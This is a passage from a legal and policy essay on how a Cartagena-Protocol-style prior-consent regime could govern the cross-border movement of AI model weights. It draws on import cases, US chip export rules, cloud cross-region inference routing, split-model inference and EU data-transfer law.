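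On the majority's reasoning, a data centre that receives one file of weights and loads it onto 500 servers has received one copy and made 500, and only the first has crossed a border. The Cartagena Protocol treats the offspring of imported seed in much the same way. But Stevens's view seems closer to how a regulator should think about the risk. The number of copies that arrive is almost no guide to how many will soon exist, so a state assessing a model would need to ask how many instances the recipient could run, and might make its consent conditional on a maximum.

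In ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission (2015), a US appeals court had to decide whether data can be an imported article. ClearCorrect made clear plastic braces. Its American office scanned models of patients' teeth and sent the scans to an affiliate in Pakistan, which designed a series of digital models of the teeth in intermediate positions and sent these back. ClearCorrect used them in Texas to print physical models and form the braces. A competitor, Align Technology, complained to the International Trade Commission, which can act against unfair practices in the importation of "articles", although only files had entered the country from Pakistan.

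The commission decided that the files were articles. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed the decision by two votes to one, holding that "articles" in the Tariff Act of 1930 meant material things. The majority relied on dictionaries from the period and on the rest of the statute, including remedies such as seizure that are hard to apply to a transmission. Judge Newman argued in dissent that Congress had meant to reach unfair competition through imports in general, and that the law should still apply when a new technology changed the means of delivery.

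If a consent treaty used "article" in the majority's sense, a developer would have to ask before mailing a drive containing a model's weights, but not before sending the same weights over the internet. That distinction would be indefensible in a rule about a model's hazards, because the hazards are the same either way. The majority's point about remedies is harder to dismiss, because customs officers can hold a drive but would have great difficulty holding data sent over the internet.

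An English court took a different view of the word in a case that did concern model weights. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty alleged that Stability had trained the model on Getty's photographs without permission, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that Stability had imported the finished model. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, it can be unlawful to import an "article" that is an infringing copy of someone's work.

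In November 2025 the High Court held that an article in this sense can be intangible, so an electronic file could qualify. Getty still lost on this claim because the judge found that the weights did not contain or reproduce its photographs and so were not an infringing copy. She later gave Getty permission to appeal. The reason Getty lost would not matter for a consent regime, since a model can be dangerous without containing a copy of anything. The ruling on articles is helpful because it at least shows that a court can apply an old law on imports to a file without much difficulty.

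Each of these results depended on the wording and purpose of a particular statute. If a treaty used terms like "importing" or "supplying" a model without defining them, national courts could therefore interpret them differently. Its drafters would do better to define the terms, as the EU did when it included electronic transmission in its definition of export.

### When the developer publishes the weights

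In all the transfers described so far, the sender knew who the recipient was. To publish a model, however, a developer only has to upload the weights once to a hosting site. People in any country can then download them, usually without asking the developer. Each download is a separate transmission, started by the recipient.

Large hosting sites commonly keep temporary copies of popular files on servers around the world, so that users can download from one nearby. The first person in Kenya to request a model might cause a copy to move from the United States to a server in Nairobi. The second person would then download the file from Nairobi, without it crossing a border. Neither would be likely to know whether their download had crossed one.

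The Cartagena Protocol defines an exporter as someone under the exporting state's jurisdiction who arranges for the export, and it is hard to identify one when someone downloads a model's weights from another country. The person downloading the file arranges the transfer, but is in the importing country. The hosting company sends the file, but does so automatically on request. The developer made the download possible, but may not know that it happened. The EU's wording would point to the developer or the hosting company, since one of them decided to make the file available to people abroad. That identifies someone to hold responsible, but doesn't narrow down which countries they should ask for consent.

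Export controls usually avoid this problem by exempting published material. The American regulations do not apply to most software and technology that is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and the EU's control list has a similar exclusion. Mondaq's account of 4E091 notes that an open-weight model's exemption would depend on the licence it was released under, so a developer that let anyone download a model but forbade them to pass it on might not have qualified. Oddly, a developer would have needed an export licence to send a powerful model to one laboratory abroad, but not to release it to everybody on terms that qualified for the exemption.

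One argument for exempting published weights from export licensing is that a licence requirement would burden honest exporters without keeping the weights from anyone. That argument applies only after publication, whereas a consent regime would have to act before it.

Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site, had more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adapted from earlier ones. Free programs let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can see what they do. Gomes concludes that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain the spread of open weights, and that restrictions without a supervised alternative may push people towards informal channels and foreign providers with less oversight.

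Some of the evidence for this last claim comes from chip smuggling. Gomes cites a network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled processors before American authorities broke it up. The case shows that people will evade controls on something scarce and valuable, and weights are far easier to smuggle than chips. But it doesn't show that most users would go to the trouble if their own government had refused a particular model and dozens of others were available. A consent rule might still work reasonably well on companies and universities, which have something to lose, while failing against a determined individual. That might be enough for a model that gives bad medical advice, but not for one that could help a single person make a weapon.

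Gomes also argues that open weights are one of the main ways for countries without advanced computing to build some AI capacity. Consent regimes are meant to protect many of these same countries. A rule that let each country refuse a model would respect its choice, but if the rule stopped publication until all of them had agreed, any one country could take that choice away from the others.

Kimi K3 shows how little time countries currently have to decide whether they want a model's weights within their borders. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its full weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a preliminary joint assessment of its cyberattack abilities. They found it well behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws, although it completed a simulated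 attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. It is encouraging that two governments produced a useful risk assessment in a week, but most countries have no such institute. Even a country that read the assessment the day it came out would have had four days to decide before the scheduled date, and it had no means of refusing the weights.

A procedure for open weights would probably have to be closer to the Cartagena Protocol's rules on maize for food than to its rules on seed. The food rules rely on a clearing-house and national import laws. A developer could register a model and its test results some weeks before publishing it. Countries that objected could then forbid their residents to download or run it, and could ask the hosting site to block requests from their territory. Users could get around the block by connecting through another country, so countries would get notice but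 only a weak power to refuse. Real prior consent would require every state where somebody might download the file to agree before the upload.

### Whose consent, and when

In the earlier example, a developer in State A copied a closed model to a data centre in State B, and a user in State C asked it questions. Under a Cartagena-style rule that covered files, State B would be the state to ask. The developer or State A would notify it and wait for its consent before sending the first usable copy. If the rule followed the American treatment of encryption, the developer could send the encrypted file at once and wait for consent before releasing the key. State A might also require an export licence, but it would decide that separately, for its own reasons.

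Once State B had agreed, the data centre could load the weights onto as many servers as the conditions allowed without asking again. If the developer later told the data centre to copy the file to State D, that would be a new crossing, and State D would have to agree. State B would now be the exporting state, even though the developer was still in State A. A substantially retrained version would presumably need fresh consent from State B, since the earlier risk assessment might no longer apply. State C would not be asked, because no copy goes there.

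If the developer published the weights instead, and the user in State C downloaded them, State C would be an importing state. Consent at the time of the download would come too late, because the user might be running the model within the hour. The developer would have to ask for consent before the upload, when it would have no particular reason to think of State C.

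## Running a model in a foreign data centre

In the simplest case, a developer sends one file to one customer, after asking the customer's government for consent. A developer that rents computers abroad sends the file to itself, and the file goes through several more stages before anyone can use the model.

### Which event is the entry

Suppose the developer in State A rents 40 servers from a cloud company in State B. The developer's staff can do all the work without leaving State A. They first copy the weights to the cloud company's storage service, which normally keeps several copies on different disks so that one failure doesn't destroy the data. When the developer starts a server, the server loads the weights from storage and launches the program that runs the model. Reading a 140-gigabyte file over an internal connection of 25 gigabits per second takes about 45 seconds.

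The developer pays by the hour or the second, so it might run all 40 servers in the afternoon and only five at night. A server loses the weights from its memory when it stops, but the copies in storage remain, and there may be others in backups or on the servers' own disks. Deleted copies may also remain for a time, because some storage services keep deleted files for a week or so in case the customer made a mistake.

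State B could treat the arrival of the file as the entry. The developer knows when it is going to send the file, and State B can still keep the model out by refusing at that point. But the rule would also cover a backup that nobody ever runs, although State B could exempt such copies much as the Cartagena Protocol exempts organisms in contained use. The rule would also have to cover weights in memory, because a developer could otherwise send them from State A straight into the servers' memory and never store a file in State B.

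The first execution is closer to the moment when the model can do harm. The cloud company can see how much power and network capacity a customer uses, but normally not which program is running, so State B would have to rely on the developer to report the first execution. By then the file would already be in the country. If State B refused consent, every copy would have to be deleted, and State B would find it hard to check that this had happened.

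If every start counted as an entry, a developer that scaled up from 5 servers to 40 each day would make 35 entries a day, or nearly 13,000 a year, which is more than any authority could review. Setting a maximum number of instances in the original consent would limit the risk without requiring a review of every start.

Arrival therefore seems the best trigger for requiring consent, with conditions on how the developer may run the model afterwards. But a developer could stop its servers, leave a backup in storage and start the model again two years later. Nothing would cross the border, so it would not need new consent. An expiry date on the original consent would cover this case.

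It is also unclear who would count as the importer, since the Protocol's definition requires someone under State B's jurisdiction. The developer makes the arrangements from State A, while the cloud company only rents out machines and may not know what is on them. Unless the developer has a subsidiary in State B, there may be no importer. State B could require the cloud company to ask its customers what they run, though the company would probably object that this is not its responsibility. The United States has recently imposed a similar duty on data centres abroad, for a different purpose.

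### The American rule on rented computing power

When the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. One supplier, Singapore-based Megaspeed, provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

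The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with the rule it released on 16 November 2026, which also removed the control on model weights. Exporters must now get a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, when they know the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies from listed countries. The requirement also covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Officials will decide applications case by case.

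A company counts as coming from a listed country if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters there. This covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore but not a Singaporean company's office in Shanghai. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number at 22, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

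The threshold is more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate Total Processing Performance (TPP), according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip's TPP is its theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A multiplication and the addition that goes with it count as two operations. If the chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The aggregate is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips concerned.

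Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It would take about 760 H100s to reach the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar estimate by TechCrunch of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 would reach the threshold.

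WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence under its exemption for small orders. The threshold is low for training but fairly generous for running a finished model. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the point at which the old control on closed weights began. But regulators enforcing a consent regime would want to know about the first copy of a model, and 760 H100s could hold the weights of ten copies of Kimi K3. Each copy takes up 5.6 terabytes, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

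Dividing the chips among several buildings doesn't avoid the threshold, because the rule adds up the computing power provided through "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The rule can also apply when the data centre's direct customer is from an unlisted country but trains a model for a Chinese company, helps to train one or provides a Chinese company with models.

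Exporters must obtain enough information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the rule presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

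### A transfer in which nothing moves

A data centre may buy its chips lawfully and only later take on a large Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires a licence even if the servers stay in the same racks with the same owner. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters without a licence must warn their buyers about this when they ship the chips.

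The Cartagena Protocol has no equivalent of the American approach to new uses. If a mill imports modified maize for flour and a farmer plants some of it instead, the maize has been put to a riskier use without crossing another border, so the importing country has to deal with the farmer under its own law. A consent regime for AI could borrow the American approach. State B might agree to a model that summarises medical records and require fresh consent if the developer started using the same copy to search for flaws in other people's software. This would be useful because a model can take on a new task without any change to its weights. It would also be hard to enforce, since the cloud company is unlikely to notice a new use, though it may notice a new customer.

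Data centres that already provided significant computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and points out that a data centre must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, or face future export restrictions. The rule does not define a "significant volume" here, although WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably has the same threshold in mind. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

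The legal basis for treating a change of customer as a transfer is uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was outside its rules, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mint reports that the bill had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. WilmerHale infers from the bureau's support that it thought it needed a new statute. The bureau seems to be using the word "transfer" to bring a service under a law about moving things.

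The bureau also claims that part of the restriction already existed. Since 2023, its rules have required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a listed country. Holland & Knight reports that, in the bureau's view, this always covered data centres where such a company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. Many operators had read the phrase more narrowly, and the bureau now invites those in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster describes the bureau's statements about past deployments as contestable.

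### The chip's user and the model's destination

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers chips sent to these five countries more likely than normal to be diverted to prohibited users, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, on different terms. In the five countries, recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports.

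These countries are host states, but the rule gives them no part in the decision. The bureau plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it mentions import restrictions and further chip controls as possible responses. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would show the Malaysian government how much computing power was in the country, but not which models were running on it.

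If a Chinese company rents all 2,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre to run a harmless translation model, somebody needs an American licence. If a French company rents them to run a model that can break into computer networks, the new data-centre control doesn't apply, although shipping the chips to Malaysia may still have needed a licence. Malaysia receives no notice of the model in either case. The rule controls chips according to who uses them, mostly regardless of where a model goes.

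That suits the rule's purpose, which is to keep computing power from rivals of the United States. The condition about providing models to Chinese companies comes closer to controlling the models, but it also depends on who receives the service, not on what the model can do. The rule is more useful to a consent regime as a precedent for making chip suppliers and data centres investigate their customers. The United States can insist on this because much of the world wants its chips. A country that hosts data centres has a different kind of power, since it can inspect the buildings and license the companies that run them.

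### A model split between countries

In all these cases, each running copy of the model is inside one data centre, or at least one country. A copy could technically be split across several data centres or countries, because different machines can hold different layers of the network and pass the intermediate results along.

In 2022, Alexander Borzunov and colleagues described Petals, a system that runs large models this way over the internet on machines belonging to different people. They tested it on BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, most of them in 70 large blocks of layers. Each machine holds a few consecutive blocks, while the user's computer converts the text into numbers at the start and the results back into text at the end. One test used 14 machines in Europe and North America, privately owned or in university laboratories, on ordinary internet connections of 100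 to 1,000 megabits per second. The machines produced about 0.8 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 300-token reply would take about six minutes, which is slow but usable.

BLOOM's weights take up 352 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. For each token, a block passes the next one a list of 14,336 numbers, or about 29 kilobytes at the same precision. If blocks 1 to 25 were in State B, 26 to 50 in State D and the rest in State E, the model could run without any single state hosting a working model. The traffic between the three countries would look nothing like the transfer of a model. If State B seized its machines, it would find about a third of the weights, which could turn one list of numbers into another but could not produce a sentence.

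This is a problem for the test suggested earlier for partial files, which was whether a transfer lets someone in the receiving country run a model they could not run before. People in State B can use the model once all three parts are connected, but so can people in State C, where there are no blocks. If each part counted as an entry, State B, State D and State E would all have to consent, and any of them could stop the model from running by refusing. A refusal might stop it only temporarily, because another participant could load the missing blocks in a fourth country. Petals works roughly this way when a volunteer's machine goes offline.

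A better solution would be to add the parts together, as the American rule does with linked data centres. Machines that jointly run one model would count as one installation, and every state with part of it would receive notice of the whole installation. If the machines are run by volunteers who don't know one another, the person who set up the network might have to send the notice.

A model can be trained in several countries without being split between them. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens of text. Thirty providers contributed machines, and up to 14 groups of processors on three continents worked at the same time. Each group held the whole model, trained it separately for a hundred steps at a time and then exchanged updates with the others. Every host state therefore had a complete but unfinished copy, which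 changed each time the groups combined their updates. A rule requiring consent for each new version would have been impossible to follow, but requiring consent to the whole training run before it began would have been manageable.

Commercial developers have little reason to split a running model between countries. The processors inside one server exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes per second, and any long-distance link slows the generation of every token. Splitting a model is more attractive to volunteers with small machines, or to somebody trying to avoid a rule about complete copies. A treaty could probably cover this with one clause on linked machines.

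### Where a scattered system is used

In NTP v. Research in Motion (2005), an American court had to decide where a system is used when its parts are in different countries. NTP owned patents on sending email to wireless devices. Research in Motion, a Canadian company, sold the BlackBerry, a handheld device whose messages passed through a relay in Canada. US patent law forbids using a patented invention "within the United States". Research in Motion argued that it could not be liable because the relay, an essential part of the system, was outside the country.

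The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this argument for the patent claims that covered a system. It held that people use a system where they put the whole of it into service, meaning where they control it and benefit from it. BlackBerry customers in the United States controlled the sending of their messages and benefited from the exchange, so they used the system there, regardless of where the relay was.

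The court decided differently on the claims that covered a method, meaning a series of steps. A method is used within the United States only if every step takes place there, and one step took place in Canada. So sending the same messages on the same equipment counted as using the system in the United States, but not as using the method there.

If a consent treaty referred to "using an AI system", the court's reasoning about systems would point to State C, where the user is, whether the model ran in one building in State B or in pieces across three countries. If the treaty referred to "carrying out the model's computations" within a state, the court's reasoning about methods would suggest that a model split across countries ran in no state at all. The treaty's drafters would have to choose between these wordings carefully.

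The court's test is less helpful about control. BlackBerry customers controlled the system only by deciding when to send a message, while Research in Motion ran the relay from Canada. An AI model's user has similarly limited control, while the developer in State A has the kind that a regulator would usually care about. A patent court could reasonably focus on the customers, because the dispute was about who was benefiting from an invention without paying for it. A consent regime concerned with accidents would have more reason to focus on the developer. State B, where the machines are, is not relevant under either approach.

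### Data embassies

States can also agree to limit the legal effect of a machine's location. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government data, such as its land and population registers, in a data centre there. Estonia wanted its government to be able to keep working if an attack or disaster disabled its systems at home. Luxembourg agreed that its officials would not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, and it gave the data and equipment immunity from search and seizure. People call such a site a data embassy. It isn't an embassy under the ordinary law of diplomacy, although the two governments drew on that law.

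An ordinary embassy is on the host state's territory, even though the host's police may not enter it. The same seems true of Estonia's servers in Luxembourg. If Estonia put a model's weights on them, the weights would be in Luxembourg, and a Cartagena-style rule would normally require Luxembourg's consent. But Luxembourg would have given up the means to check what was on the servers.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft would allow a foreign government to have a data centre in the country under its own law, on terms set by a bilateral agreement. It would also allow a cloud company to host its customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's orders. A developer in State A could then run a model in Saudi Arabia while the law of State A governed its data.

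Such an agreement is a form of prior consent, since nothing enters until the host state has signed. But the host consents to a building and a legal arrangement, and does not assess the risk of each thing that later arrives. This is reasonable for a copy of a land register, which is very unlikely to harm anyone in Luxembourg. A running model can send messages and commands to computers outside the building, including those in the host state, so the building's legal separation from the host state would offer little protection. A host state could keep the right to be told about any model run on the site and to cut the site's network connection, which its officials could do without entering the premises.

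## Cloud services that choose the country automatically

In all the arrangements described so far, a person chose the country where the model would run. Many cloud services now use software to choose the country separately for each request. A user in Nairobi could ask two questions a minute apart and get one answer from a machine in Ireland and the other from one in Japan.

### From request to answer

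Before anyone can send a request to a new version of a model, the provider copies its weights once to several cloud regions, which are named groups of data centres. A customer's program then sends a request to an address in one region, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls the source region in *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*.

Software in the source region checks the customer's account and passes the request to a load balancer, a program that shares out work among machines. The load balancer compares how busy the permitted regions are, picks one and forwards the request over the provider's network. An instance there computes the answer and sends it back through the source region.

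Sending a request to a distant data center adds little delay, because a signal crosses an ocean and returns in a fraction of a second, while a long answer takes several seconds to generate. A provider can therefore use idle chips in Tokyo at night to serve offices in Frankfurt during the day. AWS introduced this kind of routing for AI models in August 2024. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cross-region inference* (2024), the service uses the source region, where the request was made, when possible, so requests should go to other regions mainly when that one is short of capacity.

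The weights were already in the destination region before the first request arrived, so none move at this stage. A customer's program commonly resends the whole conversation with each new message, so a different region can take over partway through.

Copying the weights to a region is much like shipping seed, since it has a sender, a date and a known destination. Routing a request is much less like a shipment, because nobody decides on the individual movement, it takes milliseconds, and the model is already at the destination.

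### What a customer can fix

On Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, a customer can use a model in one region or choose a list of regions called an inference profile. A geographic profile keeps requests within an area such as the United States, the EU or Asia-Pacific. A global profile can send them to supported commercial regions worldwide, which saves about 10 per cent according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*. The destinations in a geographic profile never change, so AWS has to create a new profile to add a region. The global list grows as AWS opens new regions.

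For a government, a promise to stay within Asia-Pacific is weak, because the area includes Japan, India and Australia, which have no common law on AI. A promise to stay within the EU is stronger, since its members share many of their rules.

Customers can also forbid their staff to use particular regions, but this control can conflict with automatic routing. AWS may send a request to a region that the customer never enabled. If the customer explicitly blocks one region in a geographic profile, requests can fail even though the other regions are still allowed. AWS re:Post's *Implementing cross-region inference with Amazon Bedrock while maintaining your landing zone structure* reproduces the error message from one such case, in which the service tried to run a request in Paris and the customer's policy blocked it. Under a global profile, the permission check treats the destination as "unspecified".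 A customer can therefore refuse global routing, but apparently can't use these checks to exclude a single country.

AWS records which region processed each request, though it keeps the customer's log in the source region. Its documentation is less clear about where other data are stored. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* says that data remain stored only in the source region, although prompts and answers may move outside it. But another AWS page warns that AWS may store prompts and answers in some of the destination regions to detect abuse.

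Google's equivalent service, long known as Vertex AI, is now part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud promises to keep stored data in the location the customer chooses, and makes separate promises about where models run. If a customer selects the Iowa region, Google Cloud promises only that processing will stay within the United States. In Europe, some models run in the selected country and others may run elsewhere in the EU. Google Cloud warns customers who use the global endpoint that they "can't control or know" which region will receive a request.

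Under the 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Data residency*, Google would use another available region if the requested one could not do the processing (failover). A 2026 version no longer describes this, but it does not guarantee where processing happens for some regional endpoints, such as those in the Middle East, that support older models. Customers using these endpoints could choose a region by name without knowing where the model would run.

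Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a simpler setting, `inference_geo`, with two values. The default, "global", lets the model run in any available location, while "us" keeps it in the United States at 1.1 times the standard price. A customer in Kenya or Germany cannot use this setting to keep requests in their own country. The response includes a field for where the model ran, but this field presumably can't name any country other than the United States, since the only other value is "global". The setting doesn't apply to customers who use Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud, where, according to Anthropic, the address or profile determines the region.

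A second Anthropic setting controls where data is stored and where some supporting work, such as converting images, takes place. Its only option is the United States. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* similarly distinguishes where the company stores a customer's content from where the model processes it. Even a guarantee that covers both may not cover connected services. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* explains that a service such as Slack or Google Drive may still process data outside the United States.

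All these settings were designed for customers who worry about their own data. They control where a request may go, but they don't restrict where the provider keeps its model's weights or backups. Even if every customer chose processing in the United States, the provider could still keep weights on servers in Ireland and Japan. A host state would therefore learn little about which models were in its territory from its residents' settings.

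### What counts as a transfer in European law

European data protection law probably has the most developed rules on when data has crossed a border. It governs personal data (information about identifiable people), not the AI model that processes it. If a company in Berlin sends a request about a software error to Singapore, the law's transfer rules apply only if the request contains personal data.

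The leading early case is Lindqvist (2003). Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, put information about her colleagues on a web page. Swedish prosecutors claimed, among other things, that she had transferred personal data to countries outside the EU because people there could read the page, and that she had done so without permission. She replied that she had at most sent the data to the company hosting her page, which used a server in Europe.

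The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that loading data onto a web page was not a transfer to other countries, even though it made the data accessible there. In the passage that Interlex reproduces, the court relied on the state of the internet when the EU wrote its 1995 data protection directive, and on the lack of criteria for internet use in the directive's chapter on transfers. The court also reasoned that otherwise every upload of personal data would be a transfer to every country with internet access, so a single country with inadequate protection would oblige EU states to keep personal data off the internet.

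The same reasoning would mean that a developer who published a model's weights had not sent them anywhere. That would make a consent regime workable by excluding the releases that spread furthest. Mondaq's *The First ECJ Interpretation of the Data Privacy Directive* notes that the court did not decide whether the host's conduct was a transfer, so the reasoning would also leave open whether the company hosting the weights had transferred them.

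The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, doesn't define a transfer either. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of the EU's national regulators, therefore proposed a test in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). Under this test, a transfer occurs if an organisation subject to the GDPR for the processing in question sends personal data, or makes them available, to a separate organisation in a country outside the EU or to an international organisation. Giving the recipient a password can count as making the data available.

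Remote access from another country can therefore be a transfer, even if the data only appear on a screen. The EDPB gives the example of a foreign support company that, on behalf of European customers, looks at data stored in the EU. But if an employee of a Polish company opens the company's database during a business trip abroad, there is no transfer, because the employee is part of the company. People who supply data about themselves do not make a transfer either. A German clinic that sends a patient's notes to an AI provider in the United States makes a transfer, but a patient who types the same notes into the provider's website does not, though the provider may still have to obey the GDPR.

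This test would not suit weights. If a developer's employee carried a model to State B on a laptop, there would be no transfer, because the employee would not have given the model to a separate organisation. For personal data this is tolerable, because the employer remains bound by the GDPR wherever the employee goes. But a model in State B poses much the same risk whether the laptop belongs to the developer or to someone else.

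The EDPB's approach to responsibility is more useful. It treats a cloud company that sends personal data to another company abroad on a customer's instructions as an exporter, and it holds the customer responsible too. The clinic would therefore still be responsible if a load balancer had routed the data to Singapore. A consent regime could likewise treat whoever lists the permitted regions as having chosen all of them, even if software makes the final selection.

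The Cartagena Protocol protects the country that something enters, whereas the GDPR protects people whose data leave the EU and gives the receiving country no right to refuse the data. A consent regime could still copy the way the GDPR handles large volumes of data without regulators approving each message. The European Commission can decide that a country's protection is adequate, which allows personal data to flow there without further authorisation. Without such a decision, the sender and recipient can usually sign standard clauses written by the Commission, and one contract can cover millions of messages.

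### A million requests a day

Suppose a developer in State A puts a 140-gigabyte model in cloud regions in State B, State D and State E. Customers in State B send a million requests a day to the region there. The load balancer keeps 60 per cent of them in State B and sends 30 per cent to State D and 10 per cent to State E. The weights cross a border three times, once for each region, before the service opens. After that, 400,000 requests leave State B every day and the same number of answers come back.

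If a request and its answer together take up 8 kilobytes, the daily traffic across State B's borders is 3.2 gigabytes. At that rate, it would take about 44 days to match the size of one copy of the model. Measured by data volume, the model's arrival is a large transfer and the later ones are small, and regulators should view them in roughly the same way.

A rule requiring consent for each request would send State D 300,000 notices a day. Reading them at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, a day's work for 625 officials. If State D used the full 270 days that the Cartagena Protocol allows, 81 million requests would be waiting at any time, and each customer would wait about nine months for an answer. State D could have a computer approve requests instantly, but the computer would need general criteria. Setting those criteria would be the real decision, so this would be a standing consent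 that still required 300,000 notices a day.

Consent per request would have one advantage, which is that State D could refuse particular uses, such as questions about making weapons. But State D would have to read the private messages of people in State B to do so. It would be simpler for State D to admit the model only if the developer blocks such uses.

Under consent per region, each host state would decide before a model first arrived in a region on its territory. In the example, this would require three decisions instead of 400,000 a day. But each new version might need three more, and a cloud region usually offers many models. Google Cloud's page about processing locations lists more than 40 models from other developers, including six versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. If one provider offered 40 models in State D and replaced each twice a year, State D would have to assess 80 new versions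 a year. A large agency might manage this, but a small country's biosafety office, which is roughly what many Cartagena authorities are, probably would not.

Looking at each region separately also makes it easy to overlook failover. If State B's region stopped working, the load balancer would send all requests to the other two. If it kept the same proportions between them, State D would receive 75 per cent and State E 25 per cent, two and a half times the normal load in each. If State E had limited the number of instances based on normal traffic, the service might have to exceed that limit or turn customers away.

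The third option is consent to a standing deployment. The developer would send all three host states the same notification, describing the model, the regions, the maximum number of instances in each region (including during a failure), the location of logs and backups, and the kinds of updates it expected to make. Each state would decide for itself. If State D refused, the developer would keep the weights out of State D and remove its region from the list, and the service could still run in the other two states.

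The Cartagena Protocol already has several of the provisions needed for this. An approval can cover later imports of the same organism. Under Article 13, a country may announce in advance that certain imports can go ahead as soon as the exporter notifies it, or that they need no consent procedure. This could suit minor updates to a model. Article 12 lets a country change its decision when new scientific information appears, so it could withdraw consent if testers found a dangerous ability that the first assessment had missed. Deleting the copies would be harder, but the notification would at least list where they were supposed to be.

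Adding a region in State F would be a new crossing that requires State F's consent, but States B and E would not have to decide again. AWS's fixed geographic lists would suit this arrangement well. A global list could also work, but the provider would have to notify each new host state before opening the model there, not just update a web page. A substantially retrained model, or a higher limit on instances, would need new consent from every state affected.

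A Cartagena-style authority could administer consent per deployment, and could probably manage consent per region if there were few models, but it could not administer consent per request. Consent per deployment seems better than consent per region, because each authority would see the whole service and the three could share the work of assessing it. The authorities could also ask for monthly totals of the requests processed in each region, which would reveal a large change in use without disclosing what anyone had asked.

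Those totals would be only as reliable as the provider. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates the monitoring of requests across regions as ready to deploy, but notes that the available records show where a service admitted and routed a request, not which physical machine ran it. Ansari also finds none of the 20 mechanisms studied adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself and wants to deceive others. An authority could still reasonably rely on a commercial provider's records for routine supervision, since a provider caught falsifying them could lose its permission to operate. It would need independent proof of location before relying on them in a dispute with another government.

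## Using a model from abroad when no copy moves

If states consent to standing deployments, each country can decide whether to admit a copy of a model that would be hosted there, but it has no such decision to make when its residents only send questions to a model hosted abroad. The United States has met the same problem as an exporter. Since 2009, its officials have had to say whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses a computer or program that stays in the United States. For years they said that it generally does not, but in June 2026 they acted as if it does.

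### Three opinions on cloud computing

In reply to a company's questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that renting out computing power is outside the export rules. If the provider sent customers a program or a manual to make the service usable, that would be an export, although publicly available software was exempt. The provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

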